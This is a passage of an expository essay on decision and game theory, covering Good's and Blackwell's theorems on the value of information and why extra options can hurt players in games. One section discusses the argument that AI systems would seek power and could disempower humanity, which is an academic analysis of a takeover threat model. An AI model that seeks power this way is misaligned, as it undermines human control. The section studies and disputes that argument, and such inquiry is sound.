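# When more options help and when they hurt: lone decision-makers, strategic settings and the AI power-seeking argument

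## What counts as an extra option, and what changes when others are present

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. Game theory extends this to situations in which the result of one agent's choice also depends on what other agents choose. The two fields give different answers about whether having more options or knowledge can leave an agent worse off. For an ideal agent acting alone, the standard answer is no, because the agent can ignore any option or fact that doesn't help. When other agents can see what options or knowledge the agent has and react to it, having more can sometimes leave the agent worse off.

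A small road network in Osborne (2004), *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, shows the contrast. Two routes lead from A to B, one through X and one through Y. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes a single car 6 minutes, and a wide stretch, which takes it 20, so a driver alone on the roads needs 26 minutes either way. Then a new road opens between X and Y, which a single car can cross in 7 minutes. The lone driver can now take one narrow stretch, the new road and the other narrow stretch, and arrive in 19 minutes. If the new road took an hour, she would ignore it and still arrive in 26.

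When several drivers share the network, each additional car on either of the two narrow stretches adds 3 minutes to everyone's time there, and the new road draws cars onto both. Every driver's trip can end up longer than it was before the road opened, which economists call the Braess paradox. Each driver can still take the old route, but it now takes longer because other drivers have changed routes.

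### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary of decisions with the example of someone choosing whether to take an umbrella when leaving home. The two available acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it behind. The two states of the world, rain and no rain, are outside the person's control. An act and a state together produce one of three outcomes: the person is dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. The agent's option set, or menu, is the set of acts available at the decision, so here it has two members.

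To compare the acts, the agent needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose that being dry without an umbrella has utility 10, being dry with one has utility 6 and being wet has utility 0, and that the probability of rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, while taking it gives 6 whatever the weather. An ideal agent, one that always picks an act with the highest expected utility, leaves the umbrella at home. It would take it if the probability of rain were above 0.4.

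This ideal restricts how choices can change as the menu changes. Osborne's draft of *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2000) gives the example of a diner who always orders the same dish when the restaurant has no specials. When there is a special, the diner may order it or the usual dish, but switching to another regular dish would be inconsistent. Real people are not always consistent in this way, so the guarantee for lone agents is a claim about ideal agents. According to the draft, adding an unattractive act to a menu sometimes changes which of the other acts people choose.

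Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents decisions with several steps as trees, with points where the agent chooses and points where chance decides with fixed probabilities. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every point where it might have to choose, and it can include random choices, such as tossing a coin between two acts. Each strategy leads to a probability distribution over final outcomes, and the value of being at the start of the tree is the highest expected utility among these distributions.

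### Three things people call "more options"

In ordinary speech, having more options can mean having more acts to choose from, more information or more resources. Each affects a different part of a decision.

A new act adds an entry to the agent's menu, as a raincoat by the door gives a person leaving home a third thing to do. For the raincoat to be an extra option in the strict sense, the old acts must still be available and lead to the same outcomes. A shop that replaces its umbrellas with raincoats changes its customers' menu without enlarging it. The agent must also be able to decline the new act without being made worse off, a condition economists call free disposal. A raincoat that its owner has to carry all day, worn or not, fails that condition.

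Information adds strategies without adding acts. Someone who reads a forecast before going out still has only two acts, but now has four strategies: take the umbrella regardless, leave it regardless, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is dry. The value of the information is the expected utility of choosing after reading the forecast minus the expected utility of choosing without it. If the forecast is always right, the best strategy is to follow it, which gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The highest expected utility without the forecast is 7, so the forecast is worth 1.8. A forecast no better than a coin toss would be worth nothing.

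Resources such as money, time or fuel determine which acts are available to an agent. Osborne's draft starts with the set of all acts that could be available under some circumstances. In any given situation the agent faces a subset of these, its menu, and takes it as given. For a consumer, income determines which bundles of goods are on the menu. If prices stay the same, a richer consumer can buy everything that was affordable before and more, so for a lone agent extra money works as a larger menu. But if sellers charge wealthier customers more, some of the old bundles may become unaffordable, and the new menu then no longer contains the old one.

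### Reading a game

Two drivers, Ana and Ben, approach each other on a road with no markings. Each must keep left or right, and they pass safely only if they make the same choice. The philosopher David Lewis based his account of social convention on this kind of problem. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which each player receives 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

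| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana chooses the row and Ben chooses the column. They choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice first. In each cell, the first number is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

A best response is an act that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others are doing. If Ben keeps right, Ana's best response is to keep right too, which gives her a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and the same holds for keeping left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. Two of the four cells here are equilibria, the one where both drivers keep left and the one where both keep right. In each of the other two, either driver would do better by switching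 alone.

Osborne interprets an equilibrium as a steady state. People who have played a game many times against different opponents learn what opponents usually do, and in equilibrium that knowledge gives nobody a reason to change. The payoffs in the table do not determine which steady state a population reaches. Everyone in the United States drives on the right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats as a standard case of a social convention, a regularity that could have been otherwise.

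An equilibrium need not be good for the players, either. Suppose the cars' steering wheels are on the side that makes keeping right safer, so that both drivers now get 2 if they both keep right. Both keeping left is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would get 0. Judging whether an added option made players better or worse off means comparing an equilibrium before the change with one after it, so when a game has several equilibria, the answer can depend on which ones the players reach.

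In Osborne's chapter, payoffs only rank the outcomes, so a payoff of 2 need not be twice as good as a payoff of 1. A ranking is enough for the driving game. When players face chance or are unsure of the facts, they have to average over possibilities, so the payoffs must be utilities like those in the umbrella example.

Ana's choice depends on what she expects Ben to do, and his depends on what he expects her to do. What players know about each other's knowledge therefore matters in games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late, the fact is mutual knowledge, though each may think that nobody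 else has heard. It becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud.

The difference can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same entry, a group of diners have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone can already see, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped their face if they had seen only clean ones. The other must therefore have seen a second messy face, which can only be the diner's own. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have inferred this from the other's sitting still.

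### The guarantee and its failure

Taking an umbrella does not make rain more or less likely. Decision theorists call this act-state independence, meaning that the probabilities of the relevant states do not depend on what the agent does or learns. In a game, the other players' choices take the place of the weather, and Wheeler observes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that independence is the first condition to fail. Ana's turn of the wheel cannot cause Ben's, since they move at the same moment. But Ben's choice depends on what he believes Ana can do and what he believes she knows, so he may behave differently if he learns that she has gained an option, but has no reason to if she gains it in secret.

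A little notation separates the two things that can happen when a player's options grow. Let V(A, b) be the highest expected utility a player can get from the option set A when the others behave in the way b. Suppose the set grows from A to A′, and the others respond by moving from b to b′. Then

V(A′, b′) − V(A, b) = [V(A′, b) − V(A, b)] + [V(A′, b′) − V(A′, b)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change the extra option would bring if everyone else acted as before. The second is the reaction effect, the change that comes from the others adjusting. The same equation covers information if A and A′ are sets of strategies instead of sets of acts.

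The guarantee for lone agents is the claim that the direct effect is never negative for an ideal agent. Someone acting alone faces no reaction effect, so if this claim is true, extra options and free information never lower an ideal lone agent's expected utility. Wheeler quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's reason for the case of information: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

The claim about games is that the reaction effect can be harmful enough to outweigh any direct gain. Wheeler also quotes Osborne as saying that more information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, but may hurt a player in a game if the other players know that the player has it. The harm depends on the others knowing, and even then their reactions may help instead. Wheeler accepts the claim about games but disputes the one about single decision-makers, arguing that free information can hurt even a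 lone agent whose uncertainty does not fit a single probability for each state.

A lone decision-maker can also resemble several players, each acting at a different time. *Convention for One* describes Kate, who often wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill. She starts tipping over the bottle after taking it, as a signal to her later self. Her present and later selves are in effect playing a coordination game, but they want the same thing, so treating them as one agent does no harm. A saver who expects to raid the savings account next month is much more like two players with partly opposed interests. The standard argument for free information rules such cases out. Wheeler spells out its assumptions: the agent is certain it will choose the best act when the time comes, its preferences stay the same, and it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability.

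### The AI argument and the kinds of evidence

The difference between lone agents and players also bears on a prominent argument about artificial intelligence. The argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and disputes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and in doing so could permanently disempower humanity. Tarsney lists resources, information and keeping one's options open among the intermediate goals that its proponents expect such systems to share, so the argument covers all three senses of "more options". Its formal versions mostly describe a single agent. Tarsney's decision trees contain one chooser and chance events with fixed probabilities. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, contains a theorem on keeping options open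 and also models one agent, moving between states under fixed rules. A real AI system would act among people, and probably among other AI systems, who might notice its growing power and respond. Whether the argument still holds in that setting depends on which single-agent assumptions it needs.

The evidence on these questions comes from proofs, worked games, laboratory experiments, traffic observations and simulations. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold in a given case. A single worked game in which a player loses by gaining an option is enough to show that the guarantee does not extend to games in general, though it doesn't show how often such games arise. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts, usually by paying volunteers according to their payoffs. Osborne points out that these experiments are difficult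 to design because the theory describes where play settles among experienced players without specifying whether 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds are enough to get there. Observations of real traffic avoid the artificial setting, but when a city closes a road, other things change at the same time. In a simulation the researcher controls everything, including how the agents react to one another, so the quality of the results depends on how well the researcher chooses those reactions.

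## The proof that extra options and free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

With no other players, b drops out of V(A, b). The claim that the direct effect is never negative then becomes V(A′) ≥ V(A) for any menu A′ that contains every act on menu A.

Let a* be an act on A with the highest expected utility, so that EU(a*) = V(A). Since a* is also on A′, the best act on A′ has at least as high an expected utility, so V(A′) ≥ V(A). V(A′) is greater only if some new act has a higher expected utility than every old one.

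In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home had an expected utility of 7 and taking it had 6. Suppose the person can also wear a raincoat, which gives 8 in dry weather and 5 in rain. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, so adding it raises the value of the menu from 7 to 7.1. If the added option is instead a leaky raincoat that gives 5 and 2, its expected utility is only 4.1. The person won't choose it, so the value of the menu stays at 7.

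The step that puts a* on the larger menu requires free disposal. Suppose the good raincoat comes with a rental charge that lowers the person's utility by 0.5 whether or not they wear it. Leaving the umbrella at home now gives 6.5 and wearing the coat gives 6.6, so the best available act is worse than the 7 the person could get before. The old act has the same name, but its outcomes are worse, so the new menu no longer contains the old one.

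In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) compares menus by the outcomes of their acts rather than by the acts' names. One menu extends another if, for every act on the old menu, the new one has an act with the same consequences in every state, ignoring states of probability zero. He also proves the result under a weaker condition, that for every old act some new act does at least as well in every state. For example, a shop that replaces its umbrellas with lighter but otherwise identical ones has removed every old act, yet its customers lose nothing, and they can agree on this even if they disagree about the chance of rain.

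### Information as a longer menu

Savage applies the same idea to information. In his example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Given the utilities he assigns, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. Then the grocer invites the shopper to taste a few. The tasting has five possible results, from discouraging to very promising, and the shopper can plan a quantity for each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 strategies.

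Four of these strategies ignore the tasting and buy a fixed quantity, so they are the four original acts. The list of strategies therefore extends the original menu, and by the menu result, tasting can't lower the highest expected utility available. In this example, tasting raises it to about 1.26, which the shopper gets by buying 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the results get better. A shopper who could learn the quality for certain would have an expected utility of 2 and would never buy two pounds.

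This argument treats the shopper as choosing a whole strategy in advance. Real shoppers taste first and then decide, based on what they believe after tasting. The proof now named after the statistician I. J. Good shows that looking first is a good idea for them too, because an agent who updates its beliefs and then picks the best act does as well as one who follows the best strategy chosen in advance.

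### The question Good was answering

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes the puzzle behind the proof. The philosopher A. J. Ayer published the puzzle in 1957 as an objection to the logical conception of probability, on which a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, and their meanings settle its value. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins has one value relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact together with many others about the race. Both values are correct on the logical conception, yet anyone would rather bet on the basis of the second. Ayer objected that the logical conception offers no reason for this preference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to take all their available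 evidence into account, but it doesn't explain why they should.

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, Good (1967) justified using all available evidence by its effect on the decisions people use probabilities to make. A bettor who ignores relevant facts makes no calculation error, but her choices have a lower expected utility than if she had used those facts, or at best the same.

Good noticed that the theorem doesn't quite fit the puzzle, since it concerns gathering new evidence, while Carnap's rule concerns evidence a person already has. Good's answer, as Torsell reports it, was to treat existing evidence as a record. Consulting the record is an observation, so the theorem implies that the person should do it as long as it takes practically no effort or money.

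### The proof, line by line

Let a stand for an act on the menu, s for a state and e for a signal the agent might receive. As before, p(s) is the probability of a state and u(a, s) is the utility of an act in that state. The joint probability of state s and signal e is p(s, e).

An agent who chooses now, without looking, gets

N = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Exactly one signal will occur, so the probability of a state is the sum of its joint probabilities with each signal: p(s) = Σₑ p(s, e). Substituting this gives

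N = maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ p(s, e) u(a, s)

An agent who looks first will see some signal e, replace each p(s) with the conditional probability p(s | e) = p(s, e) / p(e), and pick the act that is best given those new probabilities. Beforehand, the agent doesn't know which signal will come, so it weights each case by the probability of the signal:

L = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)

The factor p(e) is the same for every act, so moving it inside the maximum changes nothing. Since p(e) p(s | e) = p(s, e),

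L = Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ p(s, e) u(a, s)

The expressions for N and L now differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over signals. Write g(a, e) for Σₛ p(s, e) u(a, s), which is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the signal is e. Let a* be the best single act, so that N = Σₑ g(a*, e). For any given signal,

maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e)

because a* is one of the acts the maximum ranges over. Adding these inequalities over all the signals gives L ≥ N. The value of the information is L − N, so it is never negative.

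Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government wants to maximize total income and has a list of possible tax systems. It can impose one system on the whole United States or give each state the system that does best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as any uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well in total. Each U.S. state corresponds to a signal, and its population to the probability of that signal.

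### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and two acts. Act 1 yields a utility of 10 in state 1, act 2 yields 10 in state 2, and each yields 0 otherwise. Without information, the agent picks act 1, for an expected utility of 6. Now suppose the agent sees a signal before choosing, and the signal matches the true state 80% of the time, whichever state that is. The table gives g(a, e) for each act and signal.

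| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 | 6 |
| **Act 2** | 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 | 4 |

An agent who chooses without seeing the signal has to pick a single row, and the better row adds up to 6. Seeing the signal first lets the agent take the larger number in each column, which gives 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, so the signal is worth 2. If the signal were always right, the columns would contribute 6 and 4, for a total of 10, and it would be worth 4.

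These figures are averages, so looking at the signal can still turn out badly. With probability 0.12, the state is 1 but the signal is 2. The agent then switches to act 2 and gets nothing, when act 1 would have yielded 10. With probability 0.32, the state and the signal are both 2, and switching gains 10. The signal's value is therefore (0.32 − 0.12) × 10 = 2.

The same thing can happen when the agent learns a fact about the state. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors gives 8 in any weather, while going out gives 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so the person plans to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. Before learning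 whether it is raining, though, they should expect to gain from finding out. They have a two-thirds chance of going out with an expected utility of 10 and a one-third chance of staying in for 8, which averages about 9.3, compared with 8 if they don't find out.

### When information is worth nothing

L and N are equal if one act is best after every signal that could occur. Otherwise the information has a positive value. Torsell writes that the inequality is strict unless the set of best acts is the same after every signal, which is slightly too strong. If two acts tie for best after one signal and only the first is best after the other, the agent can choose the first act without looking and lose nothing.

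Information can change an agent's beliefs and still be worthless. In the two-state example, suppose the signal is right only 55% of the time. After signal 2, the probability of state 1 falls from 0.6 to about 0.55. State 1 is still more likely, so the agent chooses act 1 whichever signal it receives. Any signal that is right between 40% and 60% of the time is worth nothing here. A signal that is right only 20% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 80% of the time, because the agent can treat each signal as evidence for the other state.

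The value of a weak signal also depends on the payoffs. If act 2's payoff in state 2 were 13 instead of 10, the agent would switch to it after signal 2, and the 55% signal would be worth 0.16. Savage distinguishes an observation that is irrelevant to one decision from an utterly irrelevant one, which has no value for any menu. A signal is utterly irrelevant only if its probabilities are the same in every state. Blackwell's theorem gives the condition for one signal to be at least as valuable as another for every menu.

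### Hosiasson, Ramsey and Savage

The puzzle was older than Ayer's paper. Torsell finds it in C. D. Broad's *Perception, Physics, and Reality* (1914) and in John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where Keynes called it "highly perplexing." The first published solution came in 1931 from Janina Hosiasson, a logician and philosopher from Warsaw who had just spent a year in Cambridge.

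Hosiasson compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bettor who draws coins from a bag. The coins land heads half the time on average, but red ones do so 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. Suppose the bag contains only these two colors, so 40% of the coins are red, and the bettor wins 10 for each correct call. Someone who can't see the colors expects to win 500 over 100 flips. Someone who can see them calls heads on the red coins and tails on the blue ones, and expects to win 320 + 420 = 740.

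Hosiasson gave the argument twice. In the first version, the coins land heads in exact proportion to their probabilities, so the better-informed bettor actually ends up with at least as much. She didn't want to rely on that match, since she saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies, so her second version compares only expected gains. It still includes an assumption about how often each color comes up, but Torsell thinks the argument doesn't need it.

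How much she proved is open to interpretation. Pettigrew credits her with a result more general than Good's, namely that a finer body of evidence is worth at least as much as a coarser one. Torsell considers Good's theorem more general, because hers covers one highly structured series of bets. Both can be right, since Pettigrew's judgment concerns the range of evidence and Torsell's concerns the range of decisions. The core of her reasoning is the same as Good's. The act that was best on less evidence is still available to a bettor with more evidence, who therefore abandons it only for something at least as good.

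Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in January 1930, proved a version of the theorem before Hosiasson's paper appeared but never published it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Ramsey's two manuscript pages, which give a more geometric proof than Hosiasson's. Let φ(p) be the expected utility of the best act when the agent gives some proposition the probability p. Ramsey showed that φ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, so a straight line between any two points on the graph lies above it.

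In the two-state example, φ(p) = 10 × max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of state 1. The graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The 80% signal moves the agent's probability from 0.6 to either about 0.86 or about 0.27. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 0.6, but the corresponding values of φ, about 8.6 and 7.3, average 8, which is more than φ(0.6) = 6. The 55% signal moves the probability only to about 0.65 or 0.55. Both are on the same straight arm of the V, so the average of φ stays at 6 and the agent gains nothing.

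Ramsey's own graph had no straight parts because his agent sets continuous quantities, as with a dial, and a small change in belief calls for a small change in the setting. For such an agent, any signal that bears on the proposition has some positive value. The two-act example has a threshold because the agent has only two acts to choose from.

Savage published a full proof in 1954, in the first edition of his book, and used the same kind of graph to find the maximum value of information. No observation can be worth more than the gap between the curve and the straight line joining its two ends. In the example that line is at a height of 10, so at p = 0.6 the limit is 4, the value of certainty. In 1967, Good cited other work that partly anticipated his own and claimed little originality. He thought his note was valuable mainly because it connected Carnap's principle with rational choice, a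 connection he said seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had missed.

### Learning without certainty

In Good's proof, the agent becomes certain of which signal it has received. Experience is often vaguer than that. Someone who glances through a dirty window may come to think dark clouds more likely, with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.3, without becoming certain of any statement that sums up what they saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The probability of rain given clouds, and of rain given no clouds, stay as they were, and the agent reweights them:

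new p(rain) = 0.7 × p(rain | clouds) + 0.3 × p(rain | no clouds)

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information of this kind also never has a negative value, with Good's theorem as the special case in which the agent becomes certain. Skyrms sketches the argument. The agent can't describe in advance what the glance will be like, but it can list the probabilities it might end up with. It then treats "my new probability for clouds is 0.7" as the signal. Good's proof goes through with these statements in place of the original signals, provided that the agent trusts its future self in the following sense, which Skyrms calls condition M:

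p(q, given that my future probability for q will be r) = r

Skyrms then shows that the theorem holds without Jeffrey's rule. If condition M holds, the agent's present probability for a proposition equals the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely each is. This fact, which also underlies the V-shaped graph, gives the theorem when combined with the convexity of φ. The result therefore covers an agent who sits and thinks, with no idea what insight may come.

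Condition M rules out cases like that of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless and does not regard this as learning. Skyrms notes that an agent who violates the condition will accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together lose money whatever happens.

### The assumptions

All of these results assume that the agent has a single probability for each state and ranks acts by expected utility as Savage defines it. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's rival version of decision theory. Within Savage's theory, the proof needs six further conditions.

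- No cost. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and missed opportunities as costs, and Savage adds distress. He imagines a patient who could live fairly cheerfully with the fear of dying soon but not with the certainty of it, and allows that refusing to find out may be rational. If looking has a cost, the agent must subtract its expected size from L, and looking pays only if the result is still above N.
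- True information. The signal that the agent conditions on really occurred, and exactly one of the possible signals occurs. A forecast of rain can be wrong about the weather, but it must be true that the forecast was for rain. Pettigrew calls such evidence factive and partitional. The second property justifies the step p(s) = Σₑ p(s, e), and it fails for an observer whose view is too blurred to tell neighboring signals apart.
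- Rational updating. The agent moves from p(s) to p(s | e), or at least satisfies condition M, and then picks the best act. It must also be certain beforehand that it will do both. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then chooses the worst act available.
- Stable utilities. The same u(a, s) appears in N and in L, so the agent who chooses after looking must want the same things as the agent who decided to look.
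- Unchanged acts. Looking must leave the menu and its outcomes as they were. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is, because he lit it to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of reading a plot summary before choosing a crime novel, which spoils the novel.
- States that do not respond to the looking. The probabilities p(s) in N must also be the ones behind L. Reading a forecast doesn't bring on rain, but Schwarz describes a predictor who fills two boxes according to whether she expects the agent to look out of the window. The menu result needs the matching condition that adding an act leaves the probabilities of the states alone.

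## Blackwell's theorem on when one source of information is better than another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. Choosing between two signals is harder, because which one is better can depend on the decision the agent faces. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is at least as good as another whatever the agent believes and wants. By 1953, he and others had shown that this holds exactly when someone who has the first signal could produce the second by adding noise to it.

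### Experiments and garblings

Blackwell called a source of information an experiment. With finitely many states and signals, an experiment is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state. This is the table for the 80% signal from the two-state example.

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **State 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1. The table does not include the agent's prior probabilities or utilities, so people who disagree about both can use the same experiment. An experiment whose rows are all identical is utterly irrelevant in Savage's sense.

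Suppose an assistant reads the 80% signal and passes it on, but flips it at random a quarter of the time. The report is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the agent has a 65% signal. In the earlier example, state 1 had a probability of 0.6 and the right act paid 10. Following the report gives

0.6 × 0.65 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 10 = 6.5

The original signal gave 8 and no signal gave 6. If the assistant flipped a third of the signals, accuracy would fall to 60% and the report would be worth nothing in this decision.

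The 65% signal is a garbling of the 80% signal. For the general definition, let σ(e | s) be the probability of signal e in state s under one experiment, and τ(f | s) the probability of signal f under another. Then τ is a garbling of σ if there are probabilities K(f | e), adding up to 1 for each e, such that

τ(f | s) = Σₑ σ(e | s) K(f | e)

K depends on the signal e but not on the state s, because the assistant sees the signal and nothing else.

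Forgetting is also a kind of garbling. In an example from the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), one experiment is a single reading of a signal that is right 75% of the time, and the other is two independent readings. Someone who takes both readings and forgets the second is left with one, so the single reading is a garbling of the pair. If the right act pays 10 and the two states are equally likely, both experiments give an expected payoff of 7.5, because an agent who gets conflicting readings can do no better than follow the first. When state 1 has a probability of 0.6, conflicting readings favor act 1, and the pair gives 7.875 while the single reading still gives 7.5.

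### The theorem and who proved it

Blackwell's theorem is that σ gives at least as high an expected utility as τ, for every prior, menu and utility function, if and only if τ is a garbling of σ.

The 1951 paper proves only part of this. Blackwell started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who had compared experiments by the losses a statistician can achieve with them in each state. He proved that an experiment is at least as good as any of its garblings, and he proved the converse for two states. He wrote that it was not known whether the converse held for more than two. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many signals. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that does not require the number of signals to be finite.

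### Why a garbling is never better

An agent who has σ can always imitate one who has τ. After seeing e, the agent draws a made-up signal f with probability K(f | e) and does whatever the other agent would do after f. In every state, the made-up signal has the same probabilities as a real signal from τ, so the imitator gets the same expected utility. If the agent instead chooses the best act after each e, its expected utility is at least as high.

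The algebra uses g(a, e) from the proof of Good's theorem, which in this notation is Σₛ p(s) σ(e | s) u(a, s). Let d(f) be the best act after signal f from τ. The expected utility with τ is

L(τ) = Σ_f Σₛ p(s) τ(f | s) u(d(f), s)

Replacing τ(f | s) with Σₑ σ(e | s) K(f | e) and changing the order of the sums gives

L(τ) = Σₑ Σ_f K(f | e) g(d(f), e)

For each e, the inner sum is a weighted average of values of g for that signal. An average can't exceed the largest value, so

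L(τ) ≤ Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) = L(σ)

In the two-state example, g after signal 1 was 4.8 for act 1 and 0.8 for act 2. Someone imitating the 65% signal weights these by 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 3.8. After signal 2, the imitator applies the same weights to 3.2 and 1.2 and gets 2.7. The total is 6.5, compared with 8 from choosing the act with the larger g after each signal.

### Better information as a larger set of plans

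Savage's point about the grape tasting, that information lengthens the menu of strategies, also applies to comparing two experiments. A plan is a strategy that may also assign a lottery over acts to a signal. If τ is a garbling of σ, then for every plan based on τ, some plan based on σ gives each act the same probability in each state. The plans available with σ therefore extend those available with τ in Savage's sense, and the menu result applies. Good's theorem is the special case in which τ has identical rows and so carries no information, since anyone can produce a useless signal by ignoring a useful one.

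Counting plans would not show this, because without lotteries the 80% and 65% signals each allow four plans: always act 1, always act 2, follow the signal, or do the opposite. Following the 65% signal is not one of the four plans based on the 80% signal, but it has the same consequences as following the 80% signal three-quarters of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. An expected-utility maximizer never needs such a lottery, but we need it to compare the plans the two signals allow. Börgers (2023) points out in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* that if agents had no other way to randomize, pure noise would look useful because it would enlarge their opportunities.

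*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three equivalent conditions for one source of information to be better than another: the second is a garbling of the first, the first allows a larger set of plans, and every agent prefers the first. In *Ability and knowledge*, Gossner (2010) proved a related equivalence for the strategies available in games. More information gives a player more strategies. Conversely, for any two games in which some players have more strategies in the second, there are two matching games in which those players instead have more information in the second. His result doesn't establish whether having more strategies benefits a player.

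### Why nothing short of garbling is enough

The converse is harder because σ might match τ by imitating it differently in each decision, while the theorem requires a single garbling that works for all of them. The lecture notes follow a short proof from de Oliveira (2018), *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, which avoids this problem through a clever choice of menu.

Suppose τ is not a garbling of σ, and a menu has one act for each signal of τ. Someone who observes τ can choose the act that matches the signal. The probabilities of the acts in each state then form the same table as τ. No plan based on σ can produce that table, because such a plan would be a garbling that turns σ into τ.

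The tables that plans based on σ can produce form a convex set, since tossing a coin between two plans gives the average of their tables. The table of τ lies outside this set. A standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, then guarantees that there are numbers v(a, s) for which

Σ v(a, s) × (probability of a in s)

is larger for τ's table than for any table available from σ. Now treat v(a, s) as the utility of act a in state s and let all states be equally likely. An agent with these utilities does strictly better with τ. So if no agent prefers τ, it must be a garbling of σ.

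An example from Blackwell, with numbers filled in, shows that someone can prefer a nearly uninformative source over one that seems far more informative. One lamp never lights in state 1, lights half the time in state 2 and always lights in state 3. A second lamp lights with probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. Any garbling of the first lamp has a middle probability halfway between the other two. Halfway between 0.49 and 0.52 is 0.505, so the second lamp is not a garbling of the first, and by Blackwell's theorem someone must prefer it. One such person thinks the three states are equally likely and can take or decline a bet that wins 1 in states 1 and 3 and loses 2 in state 2. With the first lamp, the bet has an expected value of zero whether or not the lamp lights. With the second, betting only when it lights has an expected value of (0.49 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.52) / 3, or about 0.003.

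Börgers gives another proof, using a zero-sum game. One player picks the loss from each act in each state, and the other picks a way to garble σ. If σ does at least as well as τ in every decision, then whatever losses the first player picks, the second can garble σ so that the expected loss is no higher than with τ. In equilibrium, a single garbling achieves this for every choice of losses, and only a garbling that reproduces τ exactly can do so.

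### Pairs that the theorem leaves unranked

The two lamps cannot be ranked, since the first is better for telling state 1 from state 3. This can happen with only two states. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the following pair of experiments, shown here with the second experiment's signals relabeled.

| | A: signal 1 | A: signal 2 | B: signal 1 | B: signal 2 |
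|---|---|---|---|---|
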